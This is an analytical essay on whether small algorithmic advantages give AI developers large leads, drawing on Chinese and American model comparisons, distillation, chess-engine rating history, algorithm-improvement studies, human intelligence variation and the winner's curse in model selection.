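The weakest assumption is that national totals reflect the compute behind each country's best model. As RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out, export controls affect individual training runs less than a whole ecosystem. A Chinese company can put much of its compute into one model and have little left for serving customers. If its largest run were still a third the size of the best American one, a seven-month lag would mean its methods were worse. But the gap between runs can also be larger than the gap between countries. If the outside estimate is right, GPT-4.5 used about 1,200 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

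Wang notes that American companies also have much higher revenue and attract many Chinese researchers, partly because they can offer more compute. Parrack adds that more compute speeds up research by letting companies run more experiments in parallel. America's advantage in compute may therefore have already led to better methods. If so, China's apparent efficiency is harder to explain than it looks from the table.

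### DeepSeek and the case for better methods

DeepSeek gave Chinese developers their reputation for efficiency. It released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later, and reported that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. That figure covers only chip time for the final training run, at an assumed rental price. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so it isn't comparable with an American company's annual spending on AI.

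V3's low training compute is better evidence. At 3.3e24 FLOP, it got a score that Llama 2 could not have reached with similar compute. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 2.3x for DeepSeek is therefore probably too low, though the correction for V3 doesn't apply to the company's older models that use all their parameters for each token. Finding out how far DeepSeek would move up the table would require rerunning the regression.

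More recent claims concern attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says Chinese laboratories cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude. He thinks they looked for a more efficient method because they had less compute to waste.

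The gain from such a method depends on attention's share of the total compute. If attention takes 20%, using a tenth as much compute for it reduces the total to 82%, a gain of only 1.2x. If it takes 80%, as it might with very long documents, the gain is 3.6x. The method may therefore matter much more for running long tasks than for pretraining.

People also often cite low prices as evidence of Chinese efficiency. The measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But the price of using a model depends on its size, the competition and the seller's profit margin, as well as on how good the developer's methods are. The other 25% of tasks may also be the ones where extra training compute helps most.

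### Distillation

Distillation from American models would also make Chinese developers look efficient, because their training figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. The same omission gave DistilBERT an apparent gain of more than 30x, far larger than any number in the table of lags.

In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on the outputs. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" this way since 2024, and that this let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

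Even if the agencies are right about what happened, that wouldn't show how much the distillation helped. A company can collect millions of answers from another model and still get most of its own model's ability from pretraining. Those answers are probably most useful for post-training, where good examples are expensive, and less useful for the general knowledge that a model learns from trillions of tokens. Distillation could explain why no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, because a copy usually stays behind the original, but so could a shortage of chips.

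### Published and copied ideas

Chinese developers could also keep up because ideas spread quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then competitors work out what it did and close the gap. For example, DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

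Cloutier and colleagues ran benchmarks from each era and found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era. With three eras, that trend rests on only two comparisons. By the time open models match the first closed model of an era, the frontier has usually advanced. The study also counts distillation among the ways that secrets get out, so its result can't show how much competitors learned from papers and how much from another model's outputs.

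Ideas also move in both directions between Chinese and American developers. DeepSeek published GRPO, so American companies can use it, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with an optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. A published efficiency method helps the country with more chips at least as much as the country that invented it.

The spread of ideas probably explains more of the short lag than the other two causes. The starting assumption in the table of lags is that Chinese methods are as good as American ones, which would be a strange coincidence if ideas didn't spread. If Chinese developers had missed all of the 7.5x in shared progress that Mertens and colleagues estimate, they would have been about nine months further behind. Either distillation or better methods of their own could alone explain the remaining advantage, which is somewhere between nothing and about 4x.

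Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If both take effect together, a longer lag could be due to either, so it may not show how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Comparing companies within China would be more informative. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, plans to rely on larger pretraining runs, better data and more efficient training instead of shortcuts. If its models kept up with those of companies that used similar compute but distilled heavily, distillation would look much less important.

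## What do chess programs and other classical algorithms show?

Comparisons between AI developers are hard to interpret because a model's performance depends on the compute, data and teacher models used to train it, as well as on its algorithms. Older software is easier to test because a researcher can run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one, then see which does better. Until about 2020, the leading chess programs also learned little from data. Programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand, and the program searched through possible moves and replies. If one program beat another on the same computer, it was mostly because it had better algorithms.

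### Elo ratings

Elo ratings measure a player's strength from the results of games. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point Elo lead is expected to score $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%, of the available points. The expected score is 57% with a 50-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

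From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another on standard computers and published their ratings. Sandin and Haworth (2020), in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*, give ratings from more than 150,000 games. Many programs appear on the list twice, once for each of two computers, which shows how much the faster computer helped:

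| Change of computer | Programs rated on both | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 MHz to Pentium 200 MHz | 5 | 79 |
| Pentium 200 MHz to K6-2 450 MHz | 5 | 69 |
| K6-2 450 MHz to Athlon 1.2 GHz | 13 | 90 |
| Athlon 1.2 GHz to Q6600 2.4 GHz | 6 | 116 |
| Q6600 2.4 GHz to 1800X 3.6 GHz | 12 | 45 |

The five upgrades add up to about 400 points. Rebel 8, a leading program of 1996, is rated 2341 on the Pentium 90, and Stockfish 11, from 2020, is rated 3558 on the 1800X. Faster computers therefore account for about a third of the 1,217-point rise and better programs for about two thirds. This probably understates hardware's share a little, because the SSDF often kept using a computer long after faster ones were on sale.

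Programs can also differ greatly in strength on the same computer. On the 1800X, Stockfish 11 is 470 points above The Baron 3.43, a bigger gap than all five upgrades produced. Stockfish's code is public, so anyone could have studied its methods. Publishing a method evidently doesn't guarantee that everyone uses it, though hobby programmers may prefer to write their own code.

### New programs on old computers

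Yudkowsky claimed in 2013 that in most fields where computers are visibly improving, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He called this "definitely true in computer chess". This would mean that ten years of software progress improved performance more than ten years of hardware progress did.

The SSDF list allows a direct comparison of software and hardware progress over a shorter period. Deep Rybka 3, from 2008, is rated 3072 on the Athlon. Shredder 8, which led the list at the end of 2004, is rated 2889 on the Q6600, a computer about six years newer than the Athlon. Four years of software progress therefore added 183 more rating points than about six years of hardware progress.

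The best comparison across a full decade is between Deep Rybka 3 and Stockfish 9, from 2018. On the old Q6600, Stockfish 9 is 250 points stronger. The SSDF didn't rate Deep Rybka 3 on the 1800X, whose processor came out ten years after the Q6600's, but none of the 12 programs rated on both computers gained more than 88 points on the newer one. With an 88-point gain, Deep Rybka 3 on the 1800X would still have been 162 points behind Stockfish 9 on the Q6600.

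*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) ran two versions of the chess program Stockfish with different amounts of computing. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish over that period, so a new computer wouldn't have been enough to make up the difference.

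Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with 8 times the computing power. The two versions are 379 points apart on an independent rating list and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's tests against earlier versions, but such tests exaggerate differences. Hippke divides 189 by each of these gaps and concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress. However, both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they include only the gain from software. Adding the hardware gain brings total progress to 568–820 points, of which hardware accounts for 23–33%. This is close to the share from the SSDF list, although Hippke tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less.

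The evidence from another program, Crafty, is less favourable to Yudkowsky. brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software* reports a 2010 test by Crafty's author, Bob Hyatt, in which his newest version was 360 points stronger than his 1995 version on the same computer. The post compares this with a roughly thousandfold increase in computer speed, or about ten doublings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. By that rule, faster hardware added about 600 points, and the old Crafty on a new computer would easily beat the new Crafty on an old one. The SSDF ratings suggest that hardware added only about 350 points from the Pentium 90 to the Q6600, which would make the contest roughly even.

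Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for the best programs available at each date, at least since about 2004, but it may not hold for a single program that one person keeps improving. Users can switch to whichever program is best, so they benefit from the work of many competing programmers.

The size of the software gain also depends on how it is measured. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (Christiano, 2021) proposes two matches to separate software that is better on any computer from software that is better suited to fast ones. The first would measure how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one running on an old computer. The second would measure how much an old program needs to match a new one running on a new computer. For example, the new program might need only 1% of the old computer's power in the first match, a gain of 100x, while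 the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second, a gain of 10,000x. Hippke's 32x comes from the second kind of test, so it may include some adaptation to faster computers.

### The 2008 jump in chess ratings

AI Impacts used the SSDF list to illustrate what it meant by a discontinuity. Its graph showed a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008, puts it at four years, and attributes it partly to new hardware and partly to better software. Grace had already reached the same conclusion about the cause. The SSDF had started using the Q6600 processor just as Deep Rybka 3 took over from Rybka 2.3.1, and ratings also jumped on two other lists that hadn't changed computers.

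The SSDF also tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, so it is possible to separate the two causes. The table uses the ratings from late 2008, which appear in ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, and the revised ratings from 2020:

| Step | Gain in 2008 ratings | Gain in 2020 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 to Deep Rybka 3, both on the Athlon | 141 | 149 |
| Deep Rybka 3 from the Athlon to the Q6600 | 161 | 122 |
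| Total | 302 | 271 |

Each cause accounts for about half of the jump, and the margins of error are too wide to tell which was larger. The hardware half is largely an artifact of when the SSDF upgraded its computers. It had used the Athlon since about 2001 and replaced it only after people criticised its computers as substandard, so several years of ordinary hardware progress entered the list all at once.

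The software half, a gain of about 145 points, was worth nearly three years of progress at the usual 50 points a year and would give the new version an expected score of 70% against the old one. It came from a single program, Vasik Rajlich's Rybka, whose lead on the SSDF list lasted for years. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was only 8 points stronger than Deep Rybka 3 on the same computer. But the list left out Houdini, which Grace describes as the top-rated program of 2013. Houdini's author said he had relied heavily on ideas from two open-source programs. Competitors could therefore use shared code to catch up with Rybka sooner than the SSDF list suggests.

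### Neural networks in chess

Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions. In the SSDF ratings, the gains from this change are fairly modest. According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01*, the program Arasan gained 74 points when it switched to this kind of evaluation, about as much as the 78 points from its previous update. These small networks also run well on old computers. Pedone 3.1, which uses one, was only 47 points weaker on the older Q6600 processor than on the 1800X, close to the average gap for older programs.

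Among the top programs, the gain is even harder to see. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12*, Stockfish 15 has a rating of 3574, just 16 points more than Stockfish 11 had in 2020 without a neural network. It is one point behind Lc0, which uses a much larger network. Stockfish 13 is level with Stockfish 15, and Stockfish 14 is slightly below both, so the ratings may no longer distinguish well between the best programs, which draw most of their games against one another.

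Neural networks have made a larger difference in Go. A reader of Christiano's post points out that KataGo, which was trained through self-play like AlphaGo Zero, reaches a strong amateur rank on one processor core while considering only one position per move. Older programs couldn't reach that rank even on large computing clusters.

However, running KataGo on an old computer isn't a fair test of algorithms alone, because the program contains the results of a great deal of earlier computation. Hippke's comparison has the same problem to a smaller extent, because Stockfish 13 includes a trained network and the 32x figure leaves out the computation used to train it.

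### Six fields and 113 families of algorithms

Grace looked for the same split between software and hardware in six fields: logic puzzles called satisfiability problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so they made up a third to a half of total progress. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

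Results vary widely. Solvers in satisfiability competitions improved by only 5–15% a year. One commercial program for optimization problems roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, but that kind of problem had attracted attention partly because progress on it was so fast. In a report promoting large simulations, physicists credited algorithms with a 10-million-fold speed-up of one type of calculation between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold speed-up from faster computers. Grace therefore treats many of the estimates as optimistic.

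Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to avoid choosing problems for their fast progress. They found 113 "families" of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger.

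About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Some of those problems may already have the best possible algorithm, and others may still be too hard for any known method. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new algorithm turned a hopelessly slow calculation into a practical one. The share of families that improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the problem:

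| Number of items in the problem | Families that beat hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. For smaller problems, some families have outpaced hardware, but most have not.

Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, averaging only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. This is compatible with Grace's finding of smooth progress because the two studies count different things. Sherry and Thompson ignored changes that make an algorithm, say, 20% faster at every problem size. A chess program combines many such changes, so its rating can rise steadily even if fundamental advances are rare.

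### Why gains grow with problem size

Sorting shows why the size of a problem matters so much. Bubble sort passes along a list again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. For a list of $n$ items, it may need about $n$ passes of $n$ steps each, or $n^2$ steps in total. Merge sort divides the list into single items, then merges them into larger and larger sorted pieces. Each round of merging takes about $n$ steps, and because the pieces double in size each time, it needs only $\log_2 n$ rounds. The gain from switching is

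$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

| Items | Bubble sort | Merge sort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | about 10,000 steps | 100x |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion steps | about 20 million steps | 50,000x |

The gain from merge sort is 500 times as large with a thousand times as many items, although neither algorithm has changed. People with faster computers can sort longer lists, so they benefit more from merge sort, much as developers with more compute benefited more from the Transformer.

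This calculation assumes that a step takes equally long in both algorithms. If each step of merge sort took 100 times as long, the gain would disappear at 1,000 items but would still be 500x at a million. Sherry and Thompson checked whether better algorithms tend to have such overhead. In the 65% of algorithm families for which they could count the steps in detail, the overhead had barely changed on average. There are exceptions, such as some theoretically fast ways of multiplying matrices whose overhead is so large that nobody uses them.

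### Limits of the comparison with trained models

Any correct sorting program produces the same sorted list from the same input. OpenAI noted in 2020 that efficiency is easier to measure on problems like this than in machine learning, because the difficulty of the task is clearer. Language models are harder to compare because two with the same loss may have quite different abilities. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate algorithms, the category that most resembles machine learning.

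A chess program's rating is a better analogy, since chess programs don't play perfectly either. But moving a chess program to another computer changes only how fast it runs. With language models, researchers are mostly interested in training, so the equivalent experiment is to retrain an old design with modern amounts of compute. This is so expensive that researchers have had to extrapolate from small models.

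Yudkowsky pointed out that chess enthusiasts put far less work into their programs than Intel put into its chips. If such a small community could produce two thirds of the progress, good ideas in chess were probably easy to find. AI companies now spend heavily on both algorithms and hardware, and may have already found most of the easy ideas. Another reader of Christiano's post argues that chess may also make software progress look smoother than it usually is, because a problem only has such a long, steady record if no single breakthrough solved it.

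Traditional chess programs learned little from data, which makes them convenient to study but limits what they can show about AI. Their history can't show how much of the progress in language models came from better training text.

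## What does variation among human experts and brains show?

People all have nearly the same brain design and differ little in brain size, yet a few make discoveries that most others couldn't make in a lifetime. If small differences between brains cause such large differences in achievement, small differences between AI systems might too.

Einstein is the usual example. In *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, the pseudonymous writer Towards Keeperhood (2024) describes him as only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, but able to accomplish much more. Einstein's brain didn't need three times as much training compute as an ordinary physics professor's.

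A related claim is that the human cognitive range is narrow. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* discusses a chart, associated with Yudkowsky, that puts a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with a chimpanzee far below them. If the chart is right, an AI system that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this inference with an analogy. In a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because the car already contains nearly all the design work. Someone building a first car from scratch can't conclude that it will soon be fast once it reaches two miles per hour. Similarly, the smartest people may just have better copies of a design that all humans share.

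### Humans and chimpanzees

An older version of the argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are vastly more successful in some ways, although the two lineages separated recently in evolutionary terms. If a short period of evolution produced such a large advantage, a short period of AI research might too.

AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans excel at, such as developing theories of physics. It is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at achieving that kind of success. If evolution had been selecting for human-like success all along, it could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities, in which case the jump to humans would have looked much smaller.

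Humans may also owe more of their success to language, which lets them share innovations, than to greater individual intelligence. That would make the comparison less relevant to competition between AI developers, who can all train their models on what people have written.

The comparison doesn't isolate algorithms either. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so part of the difference in ability may come from the biological equivalent of more compute. AI Impacts doubts that extra hardware would produce a sudden jump in AI, because if it brought unusually large gains, developers would probably already be using a great deal of it.

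### Brain size and genes

Brain size varies much less among people, and it predicts intelligence only weakly. An early brain-scan study found a correlation of 0.51 with IQ in healthy men, and a 2005 review of many studies found 0.33. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and got 0.24. They reran the analysis in hundreds of other reasonable ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s. The early studies were small, and researchers seem to have reported strong correlations more readily than weak ones.

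A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Test makers scale IQ to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ of only 103.6. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, add that men and women differ substantially in average brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence.

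Genes account for about half of the variation in intelligence, according to twin and family studies, but no single common variant has a large effect. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants have small effects on cognitive function. Scores that add up many such variants predicted only 4–10.6% of the variation in intelligence in the studies that Deary and colleagues review.

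Small genetic effects can add up to a wide range of intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence depends only on 1,000 equally important variants, and that everyone has an even chance of getting the better version of each. Someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, would then have about 547 of the better versions instead of the average 500, with each worth about one IQ point. The advantage would come from many small differences, which resembles Hanson's picture of innovation more than Yudkowsky's.

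### Chess players, scientists and programmers

Human performance can vary enormously. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest human rating on record when AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) appeared. By the Elo formula, the beginner would score on average about one point in 160,000 games against a player with the record rating. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that in one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

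The same page cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Shockley proposed that several moderate advantages multiply. If publishing a paper depends on eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop, a researcher who is 50% better at each will publish about 25 times as much. A tenfold gap in output therefore doesn't require a tenfold gap in any one ability, but Shockley's explanation doesn't show that one small advantage is enough to produce it.

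Many people in the software industry say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others, a claim that AI Impacts calls debated. It goes back largely to an experiment that Harold Sackman and two colleagues published in 1968. They timed 12 experienced programmers to compare working interactively at a computer with submitting programs and waiting for the results. On one debugging task, the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest. But that ratio comes from pooling people who worked under different conditions. It also measures hours spent on one small task, which may be a poor guide to the value of someone's work over a year.

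Comparing the best with the worst also exaggerates the typical difference. Suppose completion times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and someone one standard deviation slower than average takes twice as long as average. The slowest of 12 people will then typically take about ten times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 100 about 32 times as long. But two people picked at random will typically differ by slightly less than a factor of two.

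### Millidge's puzzle

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Millidge asks why people differ so much in intelligence when scaling laws suggest they should be nearly equal. By the Chinchilla formula, 20% more compute removes only about 3% of a language model's loss above the floor. Brains seem to follow a similar pattern across species, since an animal needs many more neurons to be noticeably more intelligent. Human brain volumes vary less than twofold. Yet Millidge credits people with IQs of around 145 and above with the vast majority of intellectual progress, while people with IQs of around 55 find even simple intellectual tasks very hard.

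He suggests four possible explanations and isn't confident in any of them. He guesses that a combination of two is right: many tasks may depend on a small change in loss, and harmful mutations may make some brains work worse. He also thinks the choice of tests makes the differences look larger than they are.

### Many tasks in a small change in loss

Nobody can observe a person's loss, only how well they do on particular tasks. People may be at a point where a tiny reduction in loss makes many new tasks possible. If so, a scaling law could predict loss correctly and still be very misleading about ability.

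Language models provide some support for this. OpenAI's models became able to do research mathematics after a fairly small drop in loss. However, that drop took years of work and much larger training runs, so a small change in loss needn't come from a small change in method.

This explanation also leaves open why one person's loss would be lower than another's. Brain size can't be the main reason. If each standard deviation of extra volume adds 3.6 IQ points, a person would need a brain 12.5 standard deviations larger than average to reach an IQ of 145 through size alone, and nobody has a brain that large.

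### Tests on which people differ

Questions that everyone or no one can answer are of little use in an intelligence test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, of which everybody can do 700 and nobody can do 250. On the remaining 50, one person succeeds at 10 and another at 40. A test of those 50 tasks would show a fourfold difference, but across all 1,000 tasks the two people succeed at 710 and 740, a difference of about 4%.

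IQ scores don't measure how large the differences in ability are, because they only rank people against one another. If everyone became ten times better at reasoning, the average would still be 100 after test makers rescaled the test. Some measures of ability, such as the number of digits a person can remember, have a true zero. David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used intelligence tests, concluded in 1935 that on such scales the best and worst of a thousand people usually differ only two- or threefold.

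Millidge thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because a technological advance is useful whether or not anyone chose it as a test. That is a good objection, but it concerns the value of the work, not how much people differ in ability. An inventor who is slightly better than a competitor may be the only one to solve a problem and get all the credit.

### Harmful mutations

Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones keep appearing, so everyone carries some. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes an argument that this matters especially for intelligence, because it depends on so many genes that many different mutations can impair it. If most differences in intelligence come from harmful mutations, someone with none would be considerably more intelligent than anybody alive.

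Millidge suspects that mutations make the brain's signals noisier. Noise would do the most damage to long chains of reasoning, where errors accumulate, and much less to quick tasks such as recognising an object. It would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a noisier brain needs more time to identify accurately what it has seen.

There is now direct evidence that some mutations have these effects. Chen and colleagues studied the genes of about 450,000 British volunteers and found that people with more rare, damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. For example, about one person in 2,000 had a variant that cuts short the protein made by the gene *KDM5B*, and these people scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on the reasoning test, equivalent to about 8 IQ points. An earlier, much smaller study, *The total burden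 of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no association between such variants and cognitive ability.

Genetic variants with large effects are too rare to explain most differences between people. The mutation theory therefore also depends on the thousands of common variants, and it's unclear whether the worse version of each is a fault or just a slightly different setting.

If faults explain most of the variation among people, that variation is weak evidence that small improvements in AI have large effects. A small fault can put a developer far behind its competitors even if no equally small change would put it far ahead of them. Suppose a one-line bug in one developer's training program makes learning ten times less efficient. Fixing it would make that developer's training ten times more efficient, but competitors without the bug would gain nothing from the same change.

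### Differences in architecture

Human brains might instead differ in architecture, and some designs might improve faster with size and experience than others. This would be the closest parallel to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Millidge doubts that brains differ in this way, partly because he would expect differences that large to be visible in brain scans. He would also expect architectures to come in a few distinct types, whereas IQ varies smoothly.

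Brain scans have revealed little so far. Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024), in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, found that the thickness of the brain's outer layer doesn't reliably help to predict IQ once brain volume is known. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* reports a correlation of only 0.09 between test scores and the efficiency of the brain's wiring. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, did find that among 11,289 people, those with a larger surface area in one part of the prefrontal cortex tended to be more intelligent, but this is a difference in the size of a region rather than in the brain's overall design.

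The lack of findings is weak evidence against architectural differences, because most studies are too small to detect them. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked psychological traits to the brain and found that the median study had 101 participants. A study of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more, and detecting one of 0.09 takes nearly 1,000 people. Ordinary scans also can't show the connections between individual neurons, where the important differences might be.

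### Learning settings and interests

A reader of Millidge's post suggests that brains may share an architecture but differ in their learning settings, much as two training runs can use different learning rates. For example, genes may affect how precisely two neurons must fire together to change the connection between them. Millidge agrees that this is a better explanation than architecture, because such settings can vary smoothly. He adds that large AI models usually tolerate small changes in their settings, though very bad settings ruin them. The brain may be less stable than these models when its settings change.

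The same reader thinks interests matter at least as much. A child who enjoys thinking about numbers will spend thousands of hours on them and become very good at arithmetic, while a child who prefers watching people will learn other things. By shaping interests, genes can change the data a brain learns from, even though they contain none of it. Millidge largely disagrees, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others, whatever their interests. This general factor is real, but Deary and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only about 40% of the variation in test scores. Interests could affect much of the rest, and they could matter even more for achievements that take years of work.

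Another reader points out that researchers can train the same AI model at several sizes and change nothing else. People's brains differ in size, settings, health and experience all at once, as if each training run used different settings and faulty chips. Brain size may therefore have a clear effect in comparisons between species, where averaging reduces this noise, but predict little about an individual.

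### Practice as training data

Experts also differ from beginners in how much they have practised, so the gap between them is poor evidence about algorithms. Comparing a chess champion who has studied for many years with a beginner who learned the rules last week is like comparing a fully trained model with one at the start of its training run.

Better training can improve even the best chess players. Bilalic and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players over four decades. They found that play improved substantially when personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again when chess programs began to use deep neural networks. The players' brains can't have changed much in that time, but the players had stronger opponents and better analysis to learn from.

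Comparisons between people and AI often leave out most of the range of human ability. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks, researchers have tested programs only against experts. Such tests can show when a program overtook the experts, but not how long it took to improve from an average person's level to that point.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the range of human ability were very narrow, AI systems should have crossed it quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this expectation with evidence that computers have taken decades to go from mediocre human performance to the best "in field after field".

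AI Impacts collected much of that evidence. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs took more than 30 years, and AI Impacts (2020) reports that English draughts programs also took more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs for StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about 21 years to go from beginner to a high professional level.

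AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five untrained people who had five guesses to label each photograph. The better of two trained people in another study had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet beat the untrained people in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a later network beat the trained person in 2015 with 4.5%. This range may have been easier to cross because the trained people had practised on only a few hundred photographs, whereas chess champions practise for years.

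The date when AI reaches expert level in medical imaging can be a poor guide to how well individual programs perform. Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. But Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later test of seven programs on the same 311,604 images, in which most did no better than human graders. The best program caught 86% of cases and the worst caught 51%. Differences in training images could explain this gap as easily as differences in algorithms.

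More recent systems have improved much faster on some tasks. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the score of OpenAI's models with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 70.3% during 2026. Nobody has had years to practice these games, so the gap between an average player and an excellent one may be smaller than in chess.

The number of years also depends on how quickly compute and algorithms were improving at the time. A rule of thumb is that doubling a computer's speed adds 60 Elo points. The 2,082 points between a beginner and the highest-rated human would then require about 35 doublings, or a roughly 30-billion-fold increase in computing power. That increase would take about nine years instead of 49 at the 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute that *Meek Models* assumes for the biggest AI developers. The rule probably fails over such a large range, but the calculation shows that a slow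 crossing in the past doesn't imply an equally slow one now.

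## How do selection and memorable cases distort the evidence?

Suppose a researcher tests 100 changes to a training recipe, and none of them has any effect. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, so a useless change might appear to gain 1% or lose 3%. The best of the 100 results will still show a gain of about 5%, because the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If somebody repeats that test, the expected gain is zero.

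Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that it affects the choice of the best machine learning model as well as the best treatment. It doesn't require cheating, and it also happens if 100 teams test one change each and only the luckiest team publishes. The apparent gain grows with the number of changes tried. With the same 2% error, the best of 4 useless changes appears to gain 2.1%, the best of 16 appears to gain 3.5%, and the best of 1,000 appears to gain 6.5%.

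Real improvements shrink on retesting too. Suppose the true effects of the changes also follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the measurement error is $e$. For the best of $K$ changes, the expected measured gain and the share of it that is real are

$$\text{measured gain} = \kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2} \qquad \text{real share} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard bell-curve draws, about 2.5 for 100. If $s$ is 1% and $e$ is 2%, the best change appears to gain 5.6%, but only a fifth of that is real, so a retest should find about 1.1%. Large effects are much safer. A 2% error can't make a useless change look like the Transformer.

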